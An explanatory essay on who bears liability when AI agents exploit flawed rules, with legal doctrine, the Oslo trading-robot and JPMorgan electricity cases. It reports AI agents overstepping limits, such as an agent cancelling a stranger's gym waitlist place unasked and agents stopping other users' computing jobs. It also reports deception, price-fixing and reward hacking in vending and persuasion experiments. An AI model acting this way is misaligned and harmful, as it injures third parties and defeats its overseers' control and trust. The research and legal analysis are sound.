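# Who is liable when autonomous agents exploit incentives someone else designed

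## What happens when an agent exploits someone else's rules, and who is involved?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with little supervision. It can open websites, make bookings, place orders and trade. It acts under rules that another party wrote, such as the limits of a booking system, the ranking formula of an online marketplace or the payment formula of an electricity market. Sometimes a flaw in those rules rewards conduct that hurts someone. If an agent exploits the flaw, courts may have to decide who bears the loss. They have decided very few disputes about AI agents, so most of the relevant law comes from cases about people and much simpler programs.

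In a small incident in Australia, public since August 2026, an AI agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system and a stranger lost their place on a waitlist. Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, left his gym bookings to an assistant that ran on the agent software OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its language model, as Sharma reported in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026). The agent found a security flaw and booked classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a popular class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Yangtse Evening Post's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Australia's ABC News, describes what followed. The booking system checked a customer's authorisation for a new booking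 but not for a cancellation. The agent tried cancelling the place of the stranger at the top of the waitlist, and it worked. Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't, because only the stranger could rejoin, and only at the end of the line.

### The parties

The rule designer is whoever created the rules, payments, rankings or counterparty program that the agent responds to. In the gym case, the designer is the maker of the booking software, perhaps together with the gym. The operator is the person or firm that puts an agent to work and gives it a goal, in this case Andrew. The developers are Anthropic, which built the model, and the makers of OpenClaw, who built the software around it. The victim is the stranger who lost a place.

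Each of these labels can cover several firms. The law firm Enyo Law describes an AI supply chain of data providers, foundation model developers, application developers and users, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud company that hosts the model. Both lists cover only the agent's side of the transaction and omit the party whose rules the agent exploited. The lawyers in the Yangtse Evening Post account included that party. They thought it was unclear whether the user, the AI developer or the maker of the flawed software would be liable.

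The agent itself cannot be the liable party because, as the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not settle whether the developer or the operator pays, and it does not apply to a rule designer whose formula involves no AI.

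### Where the loss falls

Sometimes the rule designer loses its own money. Two day traders in Oslo profited by working out how a broker's trading robot set its prices. JPMorgan's electricity bidding was close to this pattern because the bank drew payments from the market operators' own formula, though buyers of power ultimately bore the cost. A rule designer in this position can rewrite the rule, forbid the conduct in its contract with users, or shut the offender out, all without going to court. If it claims that someone else should cover the loss, it is therefore open to the obvious reply that it wrote the rule.

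That reply does not work against an outsider. The stranger on the gym's waitlist had not designed the booking system and had no dealings with Andrew or Anthropic. Drivers were in much the same position during a dispute between two ride-hailing companies in 2014. Lyft accused Uber employees of ordering and deliberately cancelling 5,560 Lyft rides, which wasted the drivers' time and fuel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber drivers accused of booking, then canceling competitors' rides*. The Independent reported that one person had opened 21 accounts and cancelled 1,524 rides, and that Uber responded by alleging 12,900 cancelled trips on its own service. The accused were people, not agents, but the drivers would have lost just as much if a program had placed the orders, and a program could have placed many more.

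Businesses and AI vendors can agree on who will pay for an agent's misconduct, but Frankfurt Kurnit notes that these agreements do not bind consumers or regulators. Someone outside the contract needs a law that gives them a claim against a party they never bargained with.

### Use, exploitation and breach

Incentive exploitation means gaining a reward under a set of rules through conduct that defeats their purpose, whether or not that conduct breaches them. Suppose a marketplace ranks sellers by the number of orders they receive. A seller who rises in the ranking by cutting prices and winning more customers has done nothing wrong, because the ranking exists to reward that. A seller who orders from its own shop and then cancels is exploiting the ranking. Its conduct complies with the rules if the terms do not mention cancellations, but it is a breach if they forbid such orders.

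Exploiting a rule is often hard to distinguish from breaking one, because rules exist both as software and as written or understood terms. The gym's software accepted the cancellation, but few customers would think the gym allowed one member to remove another. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a similar case, in which Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logged into Amazon accounts at the account holders' request. In March 2026, a federal court in California found that Amazon's claim of unauthorised access would probably succeed, because the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and granted a preliminary injunction. The case has since gone to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

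### How the law shifts a loss

A victim bears their own loss unless they have a legal ground for shifting it to someone else. Defendants pay court-awarded damages to the victim, but fines normally go to the state, so a regulator can punish a firm heavily and leave the victim no better off. Criminal punishment usually requires proof of the defendant's state of mind, while damages often do not. According to the legal forum Just Security, most ordinary American offences require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal.

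The most common ground for damages between strangers is negligence, which is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In England, a claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and foreseeable damage, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led body that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology. Its July 2026 statement on AI is one of the fullest treatments available, but it does not bind any court. Reasonable care might require an operator to test the agent before use and monitor what it does, and a rule designer to check whether a formula rewards something nobody wants.

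Foreseeability is a difficult issue because an AI system can find unexpected ways to reach its objective, a point that HSF Kramer, another law firm, draws from the draft of the same statement. English courts have generally required that the kind of damage be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. This helps victims when defendants argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

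Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it did everything a careful firm would do. The standard example is a defective product. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that in the United States an injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. When the complaint is about a product's design, though, courts may compare the design with safer alternatives, which is closer to a negligence test. It is also unsettled whether an agent counts as a product or a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

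Under either standard, the victim must connect the defendant to the loss. Factual cause usually depends on the "but for" test, which is met if the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Burges Salmon cover this test in their summary of the UK statement. More than one party can meet it. The cancellation would have failed if the gym's software had checked authorisation, and the agent would have had no reason to attempt it if Andrew had not asked for a better place.

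Legal cause is the further judgment that a factual cause should carry responsibility. A later act by someone else, called an intervening act, may end an earlier party's responsibility. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that, on the Taskforce's analysis, misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation. An agent that carries out an innocent request by harmful means does not fit that description well, because its operator intended no misuse and the agent is not a person. A rule designer who wants to rely on the agent's conduct as an intervening act therefore has to explain why it qualifies.

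### Losses of money alone

Even a victim who can prove carelessness and causation may recover nothing, because courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence. Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The rule is severe in England, although the law firm Laytons overstates it by describing such claims as "not possible".

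*Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1972 English appeal decision, is the usual illustration. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. Its owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. The owner could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

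Judges worry that, without limits on liability, a single careless act could bankrupt a defendant by costing small sums to everyone on a power grid or in a market. They add that businesses can protect themselves by contract or insurance. Economists also argue that one firm's lost sale is often a competitor's gain, so the claimant's loss overstates the loss to society. These reasons apply unevenly to incentive exploitation. The fear of endless claims is justified where an agent distorts a price that thousands of people rely on. All three reasons are weaker for a driver sent on a false errand, who belongs to a small and identifiable group, had no chance to bargain with the sender, and burned fuel to nobody's benefit.

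A defendant who took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, for instance by giving professional advice, can, however, be liable for carelessly causing financial loss. So can a defendant who caused the loss deliberately, through deceit or another of what lawyers call the economic torts. The UK statement covers only unintended harm, so it leaves out the economic torts, as Stevens & Bolton observe. A trader who personally sends drivers on false errands is therefore at greater legal risk than one whose agent comes up with the idea unprompted, even though the drivers lose the same amount.

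### Three approaches and one example

Existing doctrine does not fully settle who should bear the loss. One approach places it on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, an idea that Gabison and Xian take from a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under joint causation, a court treats two or more parties as having contributed to the harm and holds each liable for a share of it or for the whole. Strict liability can also allocate the loss, by making a chosen party pay whether or not it was careless.

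In an invented example, a marketplace ranks sellers by the number of orders placed. Each order counts as soon as it comes in, even if it is later cancelled, and summons a courier from outside the marketplace. A seller tells its agent to raise the shop's rank, so the agent places many orders and then cancels them. The couriers travel to the shop but earn nothing. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical, in which a user tells an agent to "make $1 million on a retail web platform" without specifying how.

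The marketplace is the rule designer, the seller is the operator and the couriers are the victims. The marketplace could fix its formula so that cancelled orders no longer count. The seller could restrain its agent, for instance by requiring a person to approve bulk orders. Either measure would remove most of the harm, but not all. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Who acts | Couriers' loss | Cost to the marketplace | Cost to the seller |
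|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the marketplace repairs its formula | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the seller restrains its agent | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 15 | 30 |

In this example, the couriers can take no precautions of their own and have no contract with the marketplace or the seller. Their loss is purely economic. The agent's developer has only a background role, and the example gives no figure for anything it might have done. The seller's instruction did not mention couriers or cancellations.

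## Do AI agents exploit bad incentives without being told to?

Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm depends partly on how often agents exploit bad incentives on their own. Andrew's assistant removed a stranger from a gym waitlist without being asked, but a single incident could be a fluke. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have given AI agents and trading programs a goal, placed them in settings that reward harmful ways of reaching it, and recorded what the programs did. The researchers did not tell them to deceive anyone, fix prices or interfere with other people's work.

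### Models trained to win approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and a false claim helped only if the audience preferred it to the truth.

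The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation. For each measure, El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 18.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
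|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The paper's summary gives more striking figures, such as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two numbers come from different training methods, and the 14% is a relative increase on a low base, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Many of the false claims were also small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

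Deception rose in most tests, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training. When El and Zou replaced the audience's life stories with simple demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but the average increase in election disinformation disappeared. Someone who tunes a model to win approval can therefore expect some extra deception, but can't predict how much or where.

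El and Zou designed the incentive in this experiment. In a real business, the operator or developer who tuned the model would choose approval as the target, and on social media the platform's ranking formula would determine how much approval was worth.

### Trading programs that stop competing

A program can also learn harmful conduct with nobody to deceive and no way of communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market in which a few speculators know more than other investors about an asset's true value. A speculator who trades heavily on that knowledge pushes the price towards the true value, which shrinks the profit on each further trade. If all the speculators trade lightly, they all earn more, and everyone else learns less from prices about what the asset is worth. But each has a reason to trade heavily, because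 doing so is most profitable while the others hold back.

Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, as Yang (2025) noted in a discussion of the paper. A Q-learning program estimates what each possible action earns, updates its estimates after every round, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Although these programs are far simpler than language models, they still came to earn profits above the competitive level, through two different mechanisms.

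One mechanism is a price trigger. Each program trades lightly as long as the price moves no more than it would if all of them were trading lightly. A bigger move suggests that one of them has traded heavily, and the others respond by trading heavily too, which wipes out the first program's gain. This works only if there is little random trading, so that the price shows fairly clearly what the others did, and if enough investors do not react to the information in prices.

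The other mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, involves no punishment. In a market with a lot of random trading, heavy trading sometimes produces a large loss through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate for heavy trading and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. It keeps trading lightly because the results of light trading vary less. The programs learn in the same way and share this bias, so they all end up trading lightly. An operator who searched its program for a plan to punish rivals would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the program was competing.

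No rule designer is clearly at fault here. The market has no defect like the missing authorisation check in the gym's software. Agents are rewarded for holding back because trades move prices in the ordinary way and each operator chose profit as the goal.

The financial commentator Aaron Brown rejects the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), because colluding requires a secret agreement and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. This is a serious objection to calling the conduct unlawful, but a much weaker argument about foreseeability, because the lack of an agreement doesn't leave other investors any better off. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable, and the programs undermine competition and efficiency without conspiring.

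### Price fixing in simulated businesses

In business simulations, some language models have used email to form cartels. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents sell to the same customers from the same location and can email each other privately.

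Andon Labs scores the agents only on money. Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest product, so the sellers all do better by agreeing to keep prices up than by fighting a price war, at the customers' expense.

Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017 in the single-player version, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,478. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to sell bottled water at $3 and raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when another machine ran out. The Kit Kat increase was ordinary opportunism, but the water agreement would be illegal between real competitors in most countries. Andon Labs also found that the model lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

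Later models did not steadily improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a successor that had stopped the deception but still fixed prices, though less often. In one case, Opus 4.8 concluded that the simulation did not prohibit price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. In another, it declined to collude because that was "probably against the rules". A clear prohibition, or the prospect of a penalty, may therefore deter some agents.

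In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

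In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, but later proposed price floors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces with rivals across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

All of these agents had ample commercial incentive, but they responded to it differently. An operator therefore cannot predict an agent's conduct from the incentive alone, or assume that the next version of a model will behave as well as the last.

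### Agents that share a resource

Agents can also harm people their users don't want to compete with. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. It compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each user.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The control software let an agent stop other users' jobs as well as its own user's, much as the gym's software let one customer cancel another's place. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and its judgments were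 not checked against those of people.

Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work overall than runs of the same scenario without it. A system owner who looked only at total output would see an improvement, even though individual users lost their jobs overnight.

Most failures in these experiments came from poor coordination, not exploitation. Many agents in large teams never acted, and others acted before reading their messages. In the computing scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent that served everyone. The study is therefore weaker evidence of incentive exploitation than the vending simulations, but it gives rule designers good reason to expect that some agents will use whatever powers the software does not block.

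Paliskara and colleagues also tested two remedies in scenarios where Claude agents put together a group food order or trip booking. First, they gave the agents written rules against overriding other users and checking out early. This helped, but the overrides continued. They also changed the software so that an agent could not check out until it had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5 teams that had previously failed to honour a user's request, 73% succeeded with this block and 46% without it.

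### Do the simulations overstate the risk?

An obvious objection to the vending results is that Andon Labs' instructions encouraged misconduct. Papirus reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* that the instructions told Opus 4.6 to do what it takes to maximise profits. The online profile *Andon Labs* notes that the Arena instructions for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Few employers who gave a shop manager instructions like these would be surprised by sharp practice.

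But pressure to make money is different from an instruction to cheat. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) covers 20 Arena runs with 13 models and 2,583 emails between agents. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged misconduct. A search of the 52 machine-readable instruction files found no terms related to deception or collusion. El and Zou's models became more deceptive even under instructions that discouraged deception. Real operators also set profit goals, and the seller in the marketplace example gives its agent a target with no limits on how to reach it.

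A harder problem is that the models often recognise a simulation, and an agent that fixes prices in a game might refuse to do so in a real shop. Andon Labs accepts that Fable 5 knew its actions hurt nobody and sometimes used this to justify them, at one point reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Andon Labs also offers a less comforting explanation, which it labels speculative. Fable 5 would collude and lie but refused to commit insurance fraud, so its limits may depend on how easily others could detect the conduct, not on how much damage it would do. The available runs cannot show which explanation is right.

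El and Zou tested whether their simulated audience resembled a real one by showing people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which closely matches the simulated result. The test shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that human feedback would have taught the model to deceive. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can check claims and punish false ones, but add that simulated customers may become realistic as more people send AI agents to shop for them.

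The pricing results may also depend on which agents compete with each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that such collusion is fragile, based on 100 repeated pricing games, many between agents that differed from each other. Real competitors may well use different models, data and settings.

There is less evidence from real deployments, and it is more mixed. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month with instructions to generate profits. Customers exploited Claude more than the reverse, talking it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was much weaker than the models of 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym incident. The agents had their own email accounts and wide control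 over their computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed strangers and disclosed private information, but they usually waited for a person to tell them what to do. Technical faults may explain some of that passivity, since scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Agents have also taken harmful shortcuts outside simulations, as in the gym booking and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents caused serious harm outside their test. But these cases do not make the simulated rates reliable, and "9 of 12" should not be read as the chance that a real sales agent will join a cartel.

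### Foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing its details

A victim suing in negligence does not need such a rate, because it is enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him severely. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion.

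The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a 1964 English appeal, a lid slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned a worker standing nearby. His employer could have foreseen a burn from a splash, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost.

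Lawyers would have the same argument about the marketplace whose ranking counts cancelled orders. The couriers would say that an agent told to raise a ranking might well do it by useless or harmful means that leave others worse off. The experiments support that description. The seller would say that nobody could have foreseen its agent summoning couriers to a shop and then cancelling, and none of these experiments tested that behaviour. A court could choose a description in between, such as sham orders that waste other people's time. People were already accused of doing that to Lyft drivers in 2014, so the seller would struggle to call it unforeseeable just because a program did it this time. The couriers could not argue merely that an agent might harm somebody somehow, because that would make every accident foreseeable.

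What a defendant could foresee also depends on its role. Developers can test a model before release and warn their customers. According to Papirus, Anthropic advised more care with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly. An operator who ignored that advice would have difficulty claiming surprise. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company also ran seven real vending machines by that month and monitored them for scams on customers and for reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system. This monitoring suggests that Andon Labs considered such behavior possible.

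A rule designer may know nothing about any particular agent, but it deals with many of them. Suppose each agent on a marketplace independently has a 1% chance of exploiting a flawed formula. With 300 agents, the chance that at least one will exploit it is about 95%. The marketplace can therefore foresee exploitation with more confidence than any single seller can, even though it cannot predict which seller's agent will do it or how.

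Courts judge foreseeability by what people knew when the defendant acted. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers paralysed two patients. The hospital was not negligent, because nobody knew of that danger when the patients were operated on in 1947. A firm that released a profit-seeking agent in early 2025 could try a similar defence, but it would be much harder to sustain for an agent released in late 2026, after more than a year of published experiments.

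## Is it unlawful to profit from a flaw in someone else's trading system?

Exploitation can be foreseeable and still be lawful. Traders profit from each other's mistakes every day, and profiting from a program that quotes bad prices is much like profiting from a person who does. The law prohibits market manipulation, which is trading that creates a false impression of supply, demand or price, or an artificial price. Two borderline cases had opposite outcomes. In Oslo, the courts acquitted two men who had made money from a badly programmed trading robot, while JPMorgan paid $410 million to settle a case over its profits from a badly written payment formula in California. People devised the strategies in both cases, and the software they exploited was far simpler than a modern AI agent.

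### The Oslo robot

Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading, ran a robot that kept buy and sell orders open on the Oslo stock exchange all day. The robot's selling price for each share was slightly higher than its buying price, and it earned the difference. According to Norway's supreme court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), two day traders who did not know each other noticed the same weakness. In some rarely traded shares, the robot changed its prices after every trade, however small.

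Each trader exploited this in three phases. He first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal price, and the robot raised both its buying and selling prices. He then bought only a few of the shares it offered at the new price. The robot withdrew the rest and raised its prices again, and he kept making small purchases until its buying price was well above what he had paid for the block. Finally, he sold everything back to the robot, which lowered its prices as he sold. The method also worked in reverse, when a trader sold a large block, pushed the price down with several small sales, and bought the shares back for less.

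This was profitable because a trade of ten shares moved the robot's prices as far as a trade of a thousand, so pushing them up cost very little. As an invented example, suppose the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and moves both prices by one krone after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then 10 shares each at 101, 102, 103 and 104. He has spent 104,100 kroner on 1,040 shares, and the robot now buys at 104. He sells half of them at 104 and, after the robot drops its price, the other half at 103. He receives 107,640 kroner, a profit of 3,540. The traders had to finish within minutes, before anyone else's orders broke the pattern.

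Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, and the other with 30 instances between January and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, roughly $45,000 and $29,000 at the time, though they sometimes lost money. The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 one share's price swung so much that the exchange halted trading.

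Oslo's district court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the supreme court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

### Why three judges acquitted

All five judges agreed that the trading met the statutory definition of manipulation, a point the prosecutor emphasised a month later in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012). The small purchases were real trades, but they gave a misleading signal about demand because the traders made them to move the price, not to own the shares. The resulting prices were also artificial, because they came from the robot's automatic response rather than ordinary supply and demand. It made no difference that they lasted only minutes. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that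 even a price lasting one second could be artificial.

Norwegian criminal law allows a court to acquit when conduct fits the words of a statute but is not what lawmakers meant to punish. The definition of manipulation needs a limit like this. For example, an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders hides the real demand for a share. This is misleading if the definition is read literally, but nobody prosecutes investors for it.

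Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, mainly considered how the market regarded the conduct and whether the conduct had harmed the market or could have. The traders plainly intended to move the price and had no respectable reason for doing so. But the court's experts and many market participants considered the method acceptable. The traders gave no false information and were too small to do much damage. Because they left part of the robot's offer unfilled, other investors had little reason to conclude that the shares were worth more. Their trading also helped the market in one respect by leading Timber Hill to stop its irrational price adjustments.

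Webster's most far-reaching argument, in paragraph 75, is that a firm can sensibly choose a cheaper program that others can exploit and treat some losses to alert counterparties as a running cost. The firm automates its trading to save money, and a program that nobody can exploit may cost more than it is worth. Webster was therefore uneasy about using criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to a programmed pattern. The two traders grossed just under 400,000 kroner, so leaving the flaw in place was the cheaper choice if a better program would have cost Timber Hill more than that.

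The argument is sound as economics, but the court never found that Timber Hill had made this calculation. The firm later changed its pricing, which suggests that it did not want to keep losing money this way. A firm can also accept a loss only on its own behalf, so the argument fails when the loss passes to someone who had no say in the design. Webster reached the result with doubt, even on these favourable facts.

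### The dissent

Judge Tønder, joined by one colleague, answered the majority point by point in paragraphs 91 to 95. Earlier Norwegian guidance had accepted some trades that influence prices, such as those that steady a share price around a new issue, but those trades had a purpose beyond profiting from the price movement. The Oslo trades had no such purpose. The men had also done more than expose a weakness, because they exploited it for months until someone caught them. They should have told the financial regulator about it and asked whether they could continue.

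Tønder also rejected the comparison with a bad human trader. A person who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop. The robot could not correct itself, so it kept producing artificial prices until the people responsible for it discovered the error. This is a good answer to paragraph 75, because a firm can hardly accept a cost it does not know about. The answer would be weaker if the firm tracked its program's losses, or if its trading agent could recognise the pattern and change its own prices.

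The dissenters doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered. Losses to others are hard to prove, but the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times about price swings in one of the shares. The swings had affected the bank's derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the share price). Tønder also thought the small sums were irrelevant, because the men traded as a business and had repeated the conduct dozens of times.

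### Would the result be the same today?

The judges applied Norway's version of a 2003 EU directive. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation later replaced that directive and has applied in Norway since March 2021. In June 2012, Knudsen listed the coming regulation as an open question, as well as whether the authorities could still make such traders give up their profits.

The regulation probably makes an acquittal harder. Its definition of manipulation still covers misleading signals and artificial prices, and it expressly mentions algorithmic trading. It still excuses such trading only if the trader had legitimate reasons and the regulator has accepted the practice. All five judges thought the Oslo trades met that definition and fell outside that excuse, so the traders would again depend on an unwritten exception. Tønder had already objected that a generous exception undermines common European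 rules. That objection is stronger now, because a regulation becomes national law as it stands, while each country writes a directive into its own law. A Norwegian court could still hold that criminal punishment requires more than conduct that meets the definition.

### How JPMorgan turned a loss into a profit

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is a nonprofit that runs the state's wholesale electricity market. It chooses which power plants will run, first in a day-ahead market and then in a real-time market that adjusts the plan. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve its rules, which are called a tariff.

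The market price may be too low to cover a plant's cost of starting up and running at its lowest stable output. CAISO therefore guarantees each plant it selects at least the price it bid, and makes up any shortfall with a make-whole payment. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) gives the example of a plant that bids $50 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $30, in which case CAISO adds $20. The guarantee is based on the bid rather than the plant's actual spending, and the tariff let owners price their minimum output at up to twice its estimated cost.

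JPMorgan had rights to old gas plants in Southern California that usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. Two units at Huntington Beach lost money for the first eight months of 2010. In September, the bank's traders changed their bids.

For one of these units, the traders priced the first 91 megawatt-hours in each hour at $8,199, or about $90 each. For everything above that, up to about 225 megawatt-hours, they bid minus $30 per megawatt-hour, offering to pay CAISO to take the power. A full hour's output therefore appeared to cost $8,199 minus $4,020, or less than $19 per megawatt-hour, so CAISO's software scheduled the plant. In the real-time market, the traders then bid slightly above the expected price to buy back the extra energy, and CAISO told the plant to run at its minimum.

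The make-whole formula was meant to subtract the plant's market revenue from its bid costs. But it first multiplied that revenue by a fraction: the energy delivered above the plant's minimum output, divided by the energy scheduled above it. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) records CAISO's illustration of a plant with a minimum of 100 megawatts, which sells 400 in the day-ahead market and delivers 100. The fraction is (100 − 100) ÷ (400 − 100), or zero, so the formula subtracts no revenue. CAISO paid the full price of the minimum output, and JPMorgan kept its market revenue as well. The zero also largely cancelled the effect of the negative bids, which would otherwise have reduced the payment.

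The settlement gives the figures for one Huntington Beach unit on 22 September 2010.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead market revenue | $143,930 |
| Energy bought back in real time | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent and other fixed costs | $125,382 |

Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million after the make-whole payments. In October 2010, staff sent executives an optimistic projection that all the bank's California plants would make $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit by 2018.

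FERC's enforcement staff identified 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which the bank began during the investigation. One worked because a plant cannot shut down instantly. The traders bid low for the last hours of one day, so that CAISO scheduled the plant at high output, and then asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next. CAISO had to pay that price while the plant slowed down, although power was selling for about $12. In Michigan, a similar scheme would have earned about $2.5 million on $123,000 of gas if a human operator had not intervened.

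### What the settlement established

On 30 July 2013, FERC approved a $410 million settlement with JPMorgan. The bank paid a $285 million penalty to the US Treasury and gave up $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to benefit California's electricity customers and $1 million to customers in the Midwest. About 70% of the money therefore went to the government rather than to the people who had overpaid.

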